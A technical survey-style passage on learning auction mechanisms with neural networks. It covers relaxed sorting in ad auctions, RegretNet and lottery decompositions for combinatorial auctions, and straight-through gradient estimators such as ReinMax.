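*Neural Auction* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) used NeuralSort to train an auction for Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. The auction keeps the format of the generalized second-price auction (GSP) but learns the score used to rank ads. In GSP, that score is bid times predicted click rate, and each winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept the slot.

Two networks compute the score. The first summarizes the features of the competing ads, without their bids, so an ad's score can depend on the strength of its competition. The second combines this summary with the ad's own features and bid. It uses the same arrangement of rising straight lines as MyersonNet, with five groups of 20 lines, and its inverse again gives the price.

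Liu and colleagues assume that advertisers want the best slot available below a maximum price, and care about paying less only when the slot is the same. For such advertisers, GSP is truthful. Neural Auction would also be truthful if some of an ad's features didn't depend on its bid in complicated ways. To measure the effect, they tried 100 altered bids per advertiser on 1,000 page views. No altered bid won an advertiser a better slot within its maximum price, and the best misreport cut payments by only 0.03 to 0.12 percent on average. In a first-price version, the best misreport cut payments by 13 to 22 percent.

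During training, NeuralSort gives each ad a share of each of three slots. The program multiplies these shares by the ad's payment and by its predicted clicks or sales, weighted according to the platform's priorities. A second loss pulls the relaxed ranking towards the one that would have been best in hindsight, which made training more stable. The training data were 5 million records from one day of GSP auctions, and the test data were 870,000 from the next day. The temperature falls during training, and changing the schedule made no significant difference. When ads are sold, the temperature is zero, which gives the exact sort.

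In early 2021, Liu and colleagues tested the auction on 1 percent of Taobao's traffic for two weeks, covering about a billion auctions. The baseline was a version of GSP that ranks ads by a fixed combination of revenue and other goals. They also tested Deep GSP, an earlier learned auction that treats the ranking as a black box and improves its score by trial and error. They tuned both learned auctions to match the baseline's revenue, then compared the other metrics.

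| Change from the baseline | Deep GSP | Neural Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per impression | +6.43% | +11.58% |
| Orders per impression | +6.38% | +31.26% |
| Sales value per impression | +2.77% | +16.17% |

In a separate, nearly two-month test against ordinary GSP, revenue rose 5.68 percent and the other three metrics rose 14 to 19 percent.

Later advertising papers extended the idea from single ads to whole arrangements of ads. *NMA* (2022) applies the relaxed sort to complete lists, because an ad's clicks can depend on the ads around it. *Deep Automated Mechanism Design for Integrating Ad Auction and Allocation in Feed* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) returns to a single softmax, taken over whole allocations inside an AMA.

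### Random rankings at sale

*A Probabilistic Framework to Learn Auction Mechanisms via Gradient Descent* (Jeunen, Stavrogiannis et al., Amazon, 2023) studies auctions for a single slot. An ad's score is its value per click times p^α, where p is its click probability. If α is 1, this is a standard second-price auction. Other values of α change how much the click probability counts.

Their example has three ads with values 1.25, 1.00 and 1.50 and click probabilities 0.75, 0.90 and 0.50. With α = 1, the first ad wins and pays 1.20 per click, so expected revenue is 0.90. As α rises towards 1.22, the runner-up's score approaches the winner's, which raises the price to almost 1.25, the winner's full value, and revenue to nearly 0.94. Just past that point, the second ad wins instead and revenue drops back to 0.90, so the best α is immediately below the drop, as the best posted price was.

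Jeunen and colleagues smooth these jumps with SoftSort, but the resulting revenue curve still has several peaks where training can get stuck, so they also add random noise to the scores at every training step. Because the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, ranking the noisy scores is equivalent to drawing the winner with softmax probabilities, then drawing second place from the remaining ads in the same way, and so on.

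They trained a network to choose α for each ad opportunity and tested it on Amazon's auction logs with the exact rule. Estimated revenue was 1.10 percent higher than in a second-price auction when the network was trained without noise, and 1.25 percent higher when it was trained with noise. A single fixed α raised estimated revenue by only 0.01 percent, so most of the improvement came from adapting α to the context. The noise added only 0.15 percentage points, and the paper gives no error bars for that difference. The estimates also depend on the platform's own click predictions and on the assumption that advertisers would bid as before.

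The platform can also keep the noise when it sells ads, so that close contenders each win some of the time. This shows users more varied ads and gives the platform data on ads that would otherwise rarely appear. But it requires a different payment rule, because if winners paid the runner-up's price, an advertiser could bid more to win more often without paying more per click.

The solution is to draw the noise first and treat it as a fixed bonus to each ad's score. The winner then pays the lowest bid that would have won with those bonuses. In the example above, with α = 1, suppose the second ad draws a bonus of 0.05 and the others draw zero. Its score rises from 0.90 to 0.95, which beats the first ad's 0.9375. The second ad pays (0.9375 − 0.05)/0.90, or about 0.99 per click, just under its value of 1. Bidding honestly is best for every draw of the noise, so it is also best on average. In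 the logged auctions, the noise could change nearly 20 percent of the winners with no visible loss of revenue or total value.

### Agents who pick in turn

In a round robin, agents take turns picking their favourite remaining item, without payments. The result is always envy-free up to one good (EF1), which means that if one agent envies another, removing a single item from the other's bundle ends the envy. The order of the agents affects who gets what, and *Learning Fair and Preferable Allocations through Neural Network* (Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) trains a network to choose it.

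In turn-taking, each pick depends on all the earlier ones, so a smooth version has to track what is left. SoftRR does this by giving every item an availability that starts at 1. When an agent's turn comes, SoftRR shifts that agent's values so that the lowest is 1, multiplies them by the availabilities, and takes a softmax with temperature τ. It then multiplies each item's availability by one minus the share just taken. The shift ensures that a fully available item scores at least 1, while an item that is gone scores close to 0.

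Suppose two agents both value three items at 3, 2 and 1. With τ = 1, the first agent takes shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which leaves availabilities of 0.33, 0.76 and 0.91. The second agent's scores become 1.00, 1.51 and 0.91, so its largest share, 0.46, is of the second item. With τ = 0.1, both picks are nearly exact. To handle several rounds, the program copies the agents and runs one long round.

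Maruo and colleagues prove that SoftRR approaches the real round robin as τ falls to zero, provided that no agent is indifferent between two items and the number of items is a multiple of the number of agents. If the number of items is not a multiple, some agents pick after every item has been taken, and the softmax still gives them equal shares of those items.

The full network, neural round robin, scores the agents, sorts them with SoftSort and runs SoftRR. After training, it uses the exact sort and the exact round robin, so every allocation satisfies EF1 whatever the network has learned. It was trained to imitate a rule that maximizes the agents' total value, using 100 examples with 15 agents and 5 items, or with 30 agents and 10 items. It came closer to the target allocations than a round robin with a fixed order. It also beat an earlier network that only penalizes envy during training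 and almost never produced EF1 allocations. The advantage over the fixed order was largest when there were fewer items than agents. It disappeared when the items divided evenly among the agents, because every agent then gets the same number of items in any order.

The smooth rule approximated the exact one poorly in these experiments. Neither training set met the divisibility condition. An agent's values for different items also differed by at most 0.01, and the lowest temperature tried was 0.01, so the first agent's share of its favourite item was at most e ≈ 2.7 times its share of its least favourite. But the smooth rule only had to indicate which agents should go first in this task, and the network still learned a useful order, roughly from the agents with the highest average values to those with the lowest.

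### Choosing among whole feeds

Social media feeds mix ads with ordinary posts, and an ad for hiking boots may get more clicks below a friend's hiking photo. Choosing 6 of 10 candidate ads and ordering them with 18 posts gives about 10²⁶ possible feeds. *MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Illinois Chicago and Meta, uses a transformer to propose a short list of feeds. The transformer's input includes the ads, the posts and the user's interests, but not the bids.

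Once the bids arrive, the auction uses an exact maximum to choose the feed on the list with the highest welfare, meaning the total value to advertisers and users. It computes payments with the AMA formula over the same list, which makes it truthful. The weights are equal, and the value of the ordinary posts serves as the boost.

MIRT's training uses no relaxed sort. The transformer builds each feed by sampling one item at a time, and the reward for a list of 32 feeds is the welfare of its best feed, averaged over eight random sets of bids. For each user, the program generates eight lists and makes the choices in a list more likely if its reward exceeds the average of the other seven. This method, a policy gradient, needs derivatives of the choice probabilities but not of the reward, so the reward can use the exact maximum. Because the reward depends on the best feed, the transformer also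 learns to propose feeds that suit different bids.

In simulations, MIRT's average welfare was 32.0 with 32 feeds and 32.5 with 256. CGA and *NGA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two earlier systems that use the bids to build the feed, both reached 31.1, and advertisers in those systems could gain more than 10 percent of their utility by misreporting. With 18 ads and 36 posts, MIRT fell slightly behind both systems when it used 32 feeds, and it needed 256 to overtake them. Elahi and colleagues rebuilt CGA and NGA for this setting with about 200,000 parameters each, compared with MIRT's 1.4 million. They did not train MIRT's own transformer with a softmax over feeds, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the training method and how much from the size and design of the network.

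### What live tests can show

Taobao's results show that an auction trained on a relaxed sort can perform well with real users after the switch to the exact sort, with an average response time of 6 milliseconds. They do not show how much NeuralSort contributed, because Neural Auction also uses information about competing ads that Deep GSP lacks. Liu and colleagues credit the gains to both this information and the training method. They found that removing the summary of competing ads made the results worse, but they did not test Deep GSP with the same summary. The comparison with ordinary GSP is even less informative about the sort, since GSP's ranking ignores orders and sales. The two-week test also covered only 1 percent of traffic, which gave advertisers little reason to change their bids, so it could not show much about how they would respond to a full launch.

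*Deterministic-Allocation and Anonymous Joint Advertising in E-commerce Platforms* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. It reports a substantial revenue gain from a live test of an auction in which stores and brands bid jointly for slots. The auction trains exact slot assignments through a smooth approximation, but it also has a new transformer and its own payment rule.

*Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (Xie, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test on LinkedIn's advertising data, in which only the smoothing changes. The program searches for bids at which each campaign either spends its whole budget or bids its maximum. With K equivalent slots, the smooth rule gives a campaign with score s the share 1/(1 + exp(−(s − c)/τ)), where the program sets the threshold c so that the shares add to K. For scores 3, 2 and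 1, two slots and τ = 1, the shares are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45. Unlike in NeuralSort, no campaign can hold more than one slot.

With this rule, every active campaign ended within 1 percent of its budget. With the exact top-K choice and the same updates, 56 percent ended outside that range, because campaigns near the threshold kept winning and losing whole blocks of auctions. The updates used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Without momentum, the exact choice still left a third of campaigns outside the range, with bids cycling after 800 steps. Smoothing made the difference here, although the program was computing bids for a fixed auction, not learning the auction's rules.

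## Fractional allocations kept as lotteries

The methods described so far train on a smooth rule and sell with an exact one. RegretNet, Dütting and colleagues' network for several bidders, uses the smooth rule for both, and at sale it draws the winners at random with its fractional allocations as the probabilities. Expected revenue changes smoothly with the parameters on every valuation profile, so the average of the per-sample derivatives equals the derivative of the average, with no missing boundary term.

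The posted-price seller could sell chances in this way. Suppose a buyer who bids b gets the item with probability g(b), where g rises smoothly. For a single item, Myerson's theory gives the payment that makes honesty optimal, v·g(v) − ∫₀ᵛ g(z)dz. With values uniform on [0,1], average revenue is then

∫₀¹ (2v − 1)·g(v) dv.

This expression has no jumps, and its derivative with respect to g(v) is 2v − 1, so training raises the chance of a sale for values above 1/2 and lowers it for values below, until g approaches a posted price of 1/2. Randomness by itself lowers revenue here. A seller who kept the softmax with κ = 10 around a price of 1/2 would earn 0.219 instead of 0.25.

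With several items, there may be no payments that make a smooth allocation rule truthful. RegretNet therefore learns the payments along with the allocation rule and penalizes regret during training.

### RegretNet

RegretNet consists of two fully connected networks that each take all the bids as input. The allocation network computes a score sᵢⱼ for each bidder i and item j, plus a score for a dummy bidder. For additive bidders, a softmax turns the scores for each item into probabilities zᵢⱼ, as in the lottery AMA. If two bidders have scores of 1 and 0 and the dummy has 0, the first bidder wins with probability 0.58 and the second with 0.21. The designer does not set a κ, because training can move the scores as far apart as is best for revenue. Additive bidders care only about their probability of winning each item, so the seller can draw a winner for each item separately.

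The payment network outputs a fraction p̃ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays p̃ᵢ·Σⱼ zᵢⱼbᵢⱼ. The sum is the value of the bidder's expected allocation at the bidder's own bids, so a bidder who bids honestly never expects a loss.

Training minimizes

−revenue + Σᵢ λᵢ·regretᵢ + (ρ/2)·(Σᵢ regretᵢ)².

For each profile in a batch of 128, the program first looks for a profitable misreport for every bidder, using 25 steps of gradient ascent on the bid. It then holds these misreports fixed and updates both networks. Every 100 batches it raises λᵢ by ρ times bidder i's regret, so the penalty grows while bidders can still gain by lying. The misreport search needs a smooth allocation as much as the revenue gradient does. Under an exact rule, most small changes to a bid leave the allocation unchanged, so gradient ascent would not find the larger changes that benefit the bidder.

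Dütting and colleagues trained RegretNet on 640,000 profiles for up to 80 passes. With one additive bidder and two uniform items, it earned revenue of 0.554. The optimal truthful auction earns 0.550, and RegretNet exceeded this only because some regret, below 0.001, remained. With two such bidders, it earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best AMA found by grid search. Training took about nine hours for two bidders and three items, while solving the linear program for the same problem took 69 hours.

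### Bidders who want only one item

A unit-demand bidder values a set of items at the value of its best item, so a second item adds no value. The allocation probabilities must sum to at most 1 across bidders for each item, and to at most 1 across items for each bidder. RegretNet computes two sets of scores, applies a softmax across bidders to one and across items to the other, and uses the smaller of the two results for each entry. Each softmax includes a dummy that takes any unallocated probability. Because no entry exceeds its value in either softmax, both limits hold. This construction can produce any table within the limits if both softmaxes equal that table and the dummies take the remaining probability, although it can only approach entries of zero.

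The seller can no longer draw each item separately, because one bidder might win both. Take these probabilities:

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Bidder 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Separate draws would give bidder 1 both items 15 percent of the time. A joint draw can keep each bidder's odds of getting each item the same without ever giving bidder 1 both. With probability 0.5, bidder 1 gets A and bidder 2 gets B. With probability 0.2, they get the opposite items. In the remaining cases the seller keeps A, and B goes to bidder 1, goes to bidder 2, or stays with the seller, each with probability 0.1.

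Garrett Birkhoff (1946) and John von Neumann (1953) proved that such a lottery always exists for a square table whose rows and columns each add up to 1. Dummy bidders and items extend the result to tables with smaller totals. The proof also gives a method for building the lottery. Such a table always contains a complete one-to-one assignment with only positive entries. The seller gives that assignment a probability equal to its smallest entry, then subtracts this amount from each entry in the assignment. The rows and columns still have equal totals, and the table has at least one more zero, so repeating the step eventually reduces every entry to zero.

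### Exact quotas and the Sinkhorn algorithm

Some sellers owe each bidder an exact number of items. A 2021 preprint by Curry, Lyi and colleagues gives the example of display advertising, where a contract guarantees each advertiser a certain number of slots. RegretNet's minimum cannot enforce an exact number.

Suppose two bidders must each get one of two items, and the exponentials of their scores are 4 and 1 for the first bidder and 2 and 2 for the second. A softmax across items gives the first bidder probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the second 0.5 and 0.5. A softmax across bidders gives the first bidder 0.67 and 0.33 and the second 0.33 and 0.67. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each bidder and item leaves the first bidder without an item 13 percent of the time and the second 17 percent. Both bidders' probabilities sum to 1 only if the two softmaxes agree on every entry, which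 the architecture does not ensure.

*Learning Revenue-Maximizing Auctions With Differentiable Matching* (Curry, Lyi and colleagues, 2022) replaces the minimum with the Sinkhorn algorithm. In the example, the algorithm divides each row by its total, then each column by its total, and repeats. The first bidder's probabilities are 0.62 and 0.29 after one round, 0.66 and 0.33 after two, and 2/3 and 1/3 in the limit. The second bidder gets 1/3 and 2/3 in the limit, so both quotas are met.

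In general, the allocation network outputs a cost Cᵢⱼ for giving item j to bidder i. The algorithm finds the table P that minimizes

Σ PᵢⱼCᵢⱼ + ε Σ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

among tables with row totals aᵢ and column totals bⱼ. It alternates between two updates,

fᵢ = ε log aᵢ − ε log Σⱼ exp((gⱼ − Cᵢⱼ)/ε)

gⱼ = ε log bⱼ − ε log Σᵢ exp((fᵢ − Cᵢⱼ)/ε),

and then sets Pᵢⱼ = exp((fᵢ + gⱼ − Cᵢⱼ)/ε). The first update corrects the rows and the second the columns. Both are differentiable, so the program can run several rounds and differentiate through all of them.

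The row and column totals set the quotas. If each of n bidders must get exactly k of m items, each bidder's row adds up to k, each item's column adds up to 1, and a dummy bidder takes the m − kn items left over. If k is only an upper limit, a dummy item with a total of kn takes up any unused part of the bidders' quotas. The network stays the same, different bidders can have different quotas, and the final table is still a lottery over real assignments.

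The parameter ε acts as a temperature, so the table approaches a single assignment as ε falls to zero. Curry and colleagues choose ε large enough to keep gradients from vanishing but small enough that the allocations are nearly discrete. They keep RegretNet's payment rule and regret penalty, and recover known optimal auctions in several settings.

### An optimal auction with a coin toss

Training removes the randomness in the posted-price example, but some optimal auctions require it. Pavlov's optimal menu for the unit-demand buyer with values uniform on [2,3] sells either item for about 2.282 and a coin toss between them for about 2.115.

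The coin toss separates buyers who strongly prefer one item from those who care less which one they get. A buyer with values 2.6 and 2.1 gains 0.318 from buying the first item and 0.235 from the toss, so this buyer pays more to choose. A buyer with values 2.4 and 2.2 gains 0.118 from the first item and 0.185 from the toss, so this buyer takes the toss. Buyers choose an item when their two values differ by more than 1/3. About 44 percent of buyers choose an item, 53 percent take the toss and under 3 percent buy nothing.

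Without the toss, the best price for either item is about 2.215, which earns 2.113 on average. Pavlov's menu earns 2.133, about 1 percent more. Dütting and colleagues report 2.137 for both this menu and RegretNet, but they measured revenue on a sample of 10,000 buyers, and the 0.004 difference is within sampling error.

Such a lottery does not require a smooth rule at sale, since RochetNet can offer it as one option on an exact menu.

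### Odds that no lottery can deliver

Reading fractions as probabilities can fail when bidders want bundles. Suppose one bidder wants items a and b, another wants b and c, and a third wants a and c. A network gives each bidder the desired pair with probability 1/2. Each item is in two of the pairs, so its total probability is 1, and no bidder's total exceeds 1. But any two pairs share an item, so only one bidder can win in any outcome. The three chances of winning in a lottery can therefore add up to at most 1, but here they add up to 1.5. Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design*, use this example to show that fractions can satisfy the limits on items and bidders without matching any lottery.

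The error can inflate revenue. If each pair is worth 1 to its bidder, the fractional allocation creates a value of 1.5, while no real allocation creates more than 1. If the network charges 80 percent of the expected value, its computed revenue is 1.2, which the seller could not collect without charging someone more than the value they received.

Eric Budish and colleagues showed in 2013 that, roughly, a lottery always exists if the limits split into two groups such that, within each group, any two limits either cover separate entries or one covers all the entries of the other. The row and column limits of an assignment table meet this condition. Item limits don't meet it when bidders buy bundles, because the bundle {a,b} counts towards the limits on both a and b, while other bundles count towards only one of them.

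Even two bidders and two items can cause trouble, as Dütting and colleagues found with this allocation:

| | Item 1 only | Item 2 only | Both items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Bidder 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The fractions of each item sum to 1. However, the lottery would have to give someone both items with probability 1/2 and give bidder 1 a single item with probability 3/4. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so the total probability would have to be at least 5/4.

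For two items, Dütting and colleagues fix this by also limiting each bidder's chance of getting exactly one item to at most the chance that nobody gets both. They prove that every allocation within all the limits is then a lottery, and they enforce the new limit with an extra softmax. They left the case of more than two items open. BundleFlow, which has a single buyer, avoids the problem by listing the bundles in each lottery.

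### Networks for combinatorial auctions

Pham, Vaze and Chin (2025), in *Advancing Differentiable Economics*, extended RegretNet to bundles with two networks: CANet, which is fully connected, and CAFormer, a transformer. Both build the probability that bidder i gets bundle S as a product,

zᵢₛ = pₛ·qᵢₛ.

The first factor is the bundle's availability, which equals the availability of its scarcest item. The second is the bidder's claim to the bundle, which is the smaller of a softmax across bidders and a softmax across bundles.

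The 2025 paper makes two errors. It cites Birkhoff's theorem to argue that the resulting allocations are lotteries, but the three pairs are a counterexample. It also normalizes availability across the items in a bundle, so an item's total probability across bundles can exceed 1. Under the formula in its proof, bidder 1 can get item 1 with probability close to 1 while bidder 2 gets both items with probability close to 1/2.

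The 2026 paper corrects both. For each item, a softmax across bundles now keeps the total availability of the bundles containing that item to at most 1. The bidders' claims to any one bundle also add up to at most 1, so no item's total can exceed 1. Pham and colleagues call this fractional feasibility and state that it does not guarantee a lottery.

With two items, however, their product guarantees one. If the pair has availability p, each single item has availability at most 1 − p. A bidder's chance of getting exactly one item is then at most 1 − p, and the chance that anyone gets both is at most p, so Dütting and colleagues' extra limit holds automatically. The guarantee fails with three items and three bidders, because availabilities of 1/2 and claims close to 1 reproduce the three pairs.

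The product also rules out some allocations that a seller could deliver, such as a coin toss that gives one bidder either item 1 or both items. The two availabilities add up to at most 1, and so do the two claims, so a network that treats the two outcomes equally can give each a probability of at most 1/4, not the 1/2 that the coin toss requires. Dütting and colleagues' minimum does not have this restriction. Pham and colleagues' layer may therefore reduce revenue in auctions where such lotteries are valuable.

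The 2026 paper adds a third network, CAGraph, which represents every bidder–bundle combination as a node in a graph. It links two nodes if they conflict because they belong to the same bidder or their bundles overlap. Each node's score then depends on the bids of its rivals, but the product layer enforces the limits, not the graph.

CAGraph's reported revenue is much higher than that of the other networks, but one result cannot come from a truthful auction. With two additive bidders and two uniform items, CAGraph earned 1.111, compared with RegretNet's 0.878. If one bidder's report stays fixed, the other faces a single-buyer auction, which earns at most 0.55 if it is truthful and individually rational. Two bidders can therefore pay at most 1.10 in total. CAGraph's measured regret was about 0.008, so either small departures from truthfulness raise revenue a lot here or the search for profitable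 misreports missed better ones.

### Rounding the airport auction

In their main application, Pham and colleagues simulate a sale of take-off and landing slots at Washington National Airport. Four airlines bid on six bundles of two slots and one bundle of all four slots. When trained only for revenue, CAGraph earned about $391,000 on average, compared with $139,000 for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which is the AMA with equal weights and no boosts.

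To sell real slots, the program uses a greedy method to turn each fractional allocation into a lottery over schedules. It finds the schedule with the largest total remaining probability, gives it a weight equal to the smallest remaining probability in it, subtracts that weight from each of the schedule's entries and repeats. If the weights add up to more than 1, it scales them all down to add up to 1. For the three pairs, this lowers each bidder's chance from 1/2 to 1/3. The conversion lowers welfare by at most the highest bundle value times the sum of the changes in the probabilities.

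For the airport test, Pham and colleagues retrained CAGraph and decomposed its allocations for 20,000 new valuation profiles. Every allocation was a lottery up to numerical error, using 15.5 schedules on average, so the program never had to scale the weights down. The slots include overlapping pairs of the kind that can make decomposition fail, so the result applies to the allocations this network learned and isn't guaranteed in general. The check also doesn't cover the network that produced the revenue figures or the synthetic auctions with three and five items.

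Payments also need rounding, because RegretNet's payment is an expected amount and charging it before the draw would bill the losers. Pham and colleagues charge only winners. An airline with a 50 percent chance of a bundle worth $40,000 and an expected payment of $10,000 pays $20,000 if it wins and nothing otherwise. They cap the charge at the winner's bid, which matters when the lottery cannot match the network's odds. In the three-pairs example with 80 percent charges, each winner would have to pay 1.2 for a pair worth 1, so the cap reduces expected revenue from 1.2 to 1.

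The draw preserved the airport auction's average revenue, but in at least a quarter of cases nobody paid anything. Pham and colleagues therefore also tried redrawing until an airline won, which raised average revenue to $536,000. Redrawing changes the odds the network was trained for, which also changes how much an airline can gain by misreporting. They measured this gain, called regret, only for the fractional rule, so it is unknown for both the single draw and the redrawn version.

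## Exact choice forward, substituted gradient backward

Revenue computed on fractional allocations can include money that no seller could collect, as the example of the three overlapping pairs showed. A straight-through estimator avoids this by running the exact allocation rule during training, so every item goes to one bidder or stays with the seller, and the recorded revenue is what the seller would have earned. Only the gradient is approximate, because it uses the derivative of a smooth function in place of the derivative of the allocation decision.

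Vilar and Saiz (2026) argue for this approach in chemistry in *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization*. They simulate reactions one event at a time. A relaxed choice would let 0.7 of one reaction and 0.3 of another happen at once, leaving fractions of molecules. Parameters that fit such a simulation may fail in an exact one. With exact events and a substituted gradient, they recovered the rates of a simple two-way reaction to within 0.09 percent. They also trained a simulated gene network with 203,796 parameters to recognize handwritten digits with 98.4 percent accuracy. They acknowledge that the gradient is biased but argue that it only needs to point in a useful direction for training.

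### How the substitution works

Geoffrey Hinton used the idea in 2012 for networks with hard thresholds, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues formalized it the following year, according to Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models*. Suppose the options have scores θ₁, …, θ_K, and D is a list of zeros with a single 1 for the chosen option. Let f(D) be the revenue and fₖ its slope with respect to the k-th entry of D. In the plain version, as Wang and Bui (2026) define it in *Beyond ReinMax*, the program draws the option with the softmax probabilities π₁, …, π_K. It then uses

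πₖ · (fₖ − Σⱼ πⱼfⱼ)

as the derivative of revenue with respect to θₖ. This is the ordinary softmax derivative, with the slopes taken at the drawn option.

The Gumbel-softmax version adds independent Gumbel noise Gₖ to each score and picks the option with the highest total, which again gives every option its softmax probability. The backward pass reuses the same noise. With

y = softmax((θ + G)/τ),

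the substituted derivative is (1/τ) · yₖ · (fₖ − Σⱼ yⱼfⱼ). The temperature τ affects only the gradient, never the choice.

An auction with an exact rule doesn't need a random draw, because the valuations already vary from sample to sample. The program can take the highest score and differentiate a softmax with sharpness κ:

```
scores  = option_values(bids) - prices     # null option: value 0, price 0
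soft    = softmax(kappa * scores)
hard    = one_hot(argmax(scores))
choice  = stop_gradient(hard - soft) + soft
revenue = sum(choice * prices)
```

The line that defines `choice` makes the substitution. `choice` equals `hard` because the two copies of `soft` cancel. When the program differentiates, it treats everything inside `stop_gradient` as a constant, so the gradient passes through the `soft` outside it. For the Gumbel version, the designer adds noise to the scores before the softmax and the argmax.

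### The posted price and the density of values

Write the revenue from one buyer as p·x, where x is 1 if the buyer's value v is at least p and 0 otherwise. Its derivative with respect to the price is x + p·(dx/dp). The naive gradient sets dx/dp to zero. The simplest straight-through estimator instead replaces the derivative of the step by 1, as if x rose one for one with v − p, so dx/dp is −1. Averaged over buyers, the two derivatives are

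straight-through: Pr[v ≥ p] − p

true: Pr[v ≥ p] − p·f(p),

where f(p) is now the density of values at the price. The simplest straight-through estimator therefore amounts to assuming that this density is 1.

For values uniform on [0,1], the assumption is correct. The gradient is 1 − 2p, and training settles at the best price, 1/2. For values uniform on [0,2], the density is only 1/2, so the estimator overstates how many buyers a higher price would drive away. The straight-through gradient is 1 − 3p/2, and training settles at a price of 2/3, which earns 4/9. This is about 11 percent less than the revenue of 1/2 at the best price, 1.

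The error also depends on the unit of money. If the designer records values between 0 and 1 dollar in cents, they are uniform on [0,100] with density 0.01. Training then settles at a price of 0.99 cents, which earns just under a cent per buyer, while the best price earns 25 cents.

A sigmoid derivative corrects most of this. The program replaces the derivative of the step with κσ(1 − σ), where σ is the smoothed probability of buying. This quantity is large for buyers whose values are near the price and small for the rest, so its average over a batch is a kernel density estimate of the density of values at the price. The window around the price narrows as κ grows.

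| Values uniform on | Substituted derivative | Price after training | Revenue at sale | Best revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0,1] | 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| [0,1] | sigmoid, κ = 4 | 0.57 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| [0,2] | 1 | 0.67 | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| [0,2] | sigmoid, κ = 4 | 1.02 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

On [0,1] the sigmoid does slightly worse than the constant. With κ = 4, training settles at a price of 0.57, where the sigmoid estimates the density as 0.76 instead of 1 because its window extends past both ends of the distribution, where there are no buyers. With κ = 10, training settles at 0.503.

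The full softmax with κ = 4 settled at 0.582 and earned 0.243, so the exact forward pass gains very little here. Both methods estimate the boundary term identically and differ only in how they count the buyers who pay. The exact forward pass is still useful in practice because the training log shows true revenue. If a run on [0,2] with a constant derivative of 1 started at the best price, the log would show revenue falling from 0.500 to 0.444. The designer could then keep the earlier version, as the validation check in *DiffAuction* does for softmax training.

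### Exact for linear objectives

When the choice is drawn at random, the bias has a more general explanation. The true gradient of expected revenue depends on the differences f(i) − f(j) between the revenues of different options. Computing them all would mean running f on every option, which takes a lot of computation if f is a large network. A straight-through estimator runs f on only one option j and replaces each difference f(i) − f(j) with a linear approximation, the slope of f at j times the step from j to i.

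Wang and Bui describe a result from 2023 that the plain estimator at temperature 1, averaged over the draws, equals the true gradient with the differences replaced by these first-order guesses. If f is linear, the tangent is f itself, so the estimator has no bias.

The revenue from a menu is linear in this sense, because it is the sum of each option's price times its entry in D. So if the program draws the buyer's option with softmax probabilities, the straight-through gradient equals, on average, the gradient of RochetNet's smoothed revenue. For the posted price with κ = 4 and values on [0,1], the price would drift towards 0.582 during training, as it does under the softmax. Each sale in the forward pass is all-or-nothing, but the program still maximizes the smoothed revenue, with extra noise from the draws. Training optimizes something different only when the forward pass uses the true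 maximum, as in the table above.

Whether f is linear depends on the formula chosen for it as well as on its outcomes. Gourevitch and colleagues point out that the true gradient depends only on the values of f at the discrete choices, while these estimators also depend on how the designer extends f to fractions. In the posted-price example, p·x² and p·x give the same revenue, since x is always 0 or 1. But the derivative of x² is 2 at a sale and 0 at a refusal, while the derivative of x is 1 at both. On [0,2] with the constant substitute, replacing p·x with p·x² moves the final price from 2/3 to 1/2 and lowers revenue from 0.444 to 0.375, although buyers' payments at any given price are unchanged.

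### Second-order corrections

ReinMax, an estimator from 2023, approximates f(i) − f(j) more accurately by using the average of the slopes at i and j, times the step between them. This is the trapezoidal rule for integrating a slope, and it is exact when f is quadratic. The program still evaluates f at only one option per draw, but ReinMax changes the weights on the slopes so that the estimate matches this formula on average over draws. The plain estimator multiplies the slopes by the covariance matrix of the draw. ReinMax instead multiplies them by half the sum of this matrix and (D − π)(D − π)ᵀ, which has the same mean but varies with the draw.

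A single buyer who purchases with probability 0.2 shows the effect. Suppose a sale earns 1. The derivative of expected revenue with respect to the score for buying is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, whichever formula the designer uses. The estimators give these averages, with the standard deviation of a single draw in brackets:

| Formula for revenue | True derivative | Plain straight-through | ReinMax |
|---|---|---|---|
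| x | 0.16 | 0.16 (0) | 0.16 (0.12) |
| x² | 0.16 | 0.064 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.32) |
| x³ | 0.16 | 0.096 (0.19) | 0.24 (0.48) |

ReinMax removes the bias for x², but its gradient estimates are two and a half times as spread out. For x³ it is also biased, but upwards. For x, the formula that fits a menu, it adds noise without any benefit.

Wang and Bui measured a similar increase in noise in a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data, in this case into discrete codes. Over 1,024 draws on the same batch, ReinMax had a standard deviation of 7.40, against 2.73 for the plain estimator, so its variance was about seven times as high. They traced the noise to the weights that depend on the draw. Replacing the drawn option in those weights with the most likely one reduced the standard deviation to 2.87, but increased the bias so much that the estimator no longer worked.

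Wang and Bui's first new estimator, ReinMax-Rao, averages the noisy part over several samples of the Gumbel noise, all consistent with the option drawn. Their second, ReinMax-CV, reduces variance in a standard way, by subtracting a correlated quantity and adding back an estimate of its mean. This correction shouldn't add bias in theory, but it does in practice because the usual code for the averaging step ignores one of the derivatives. Wang and Bui measured bias by comparing the direction of the average estimate with that of the exact gradient. Both new estimators were more biased than ReinMax but trained the autoencoders better, so here the lower noise was worth the extra bias. The averaging makes estimators of this kind about three times slower. Wang and Bui also tried other second-order rules in place of the trapezoidal one, without success.

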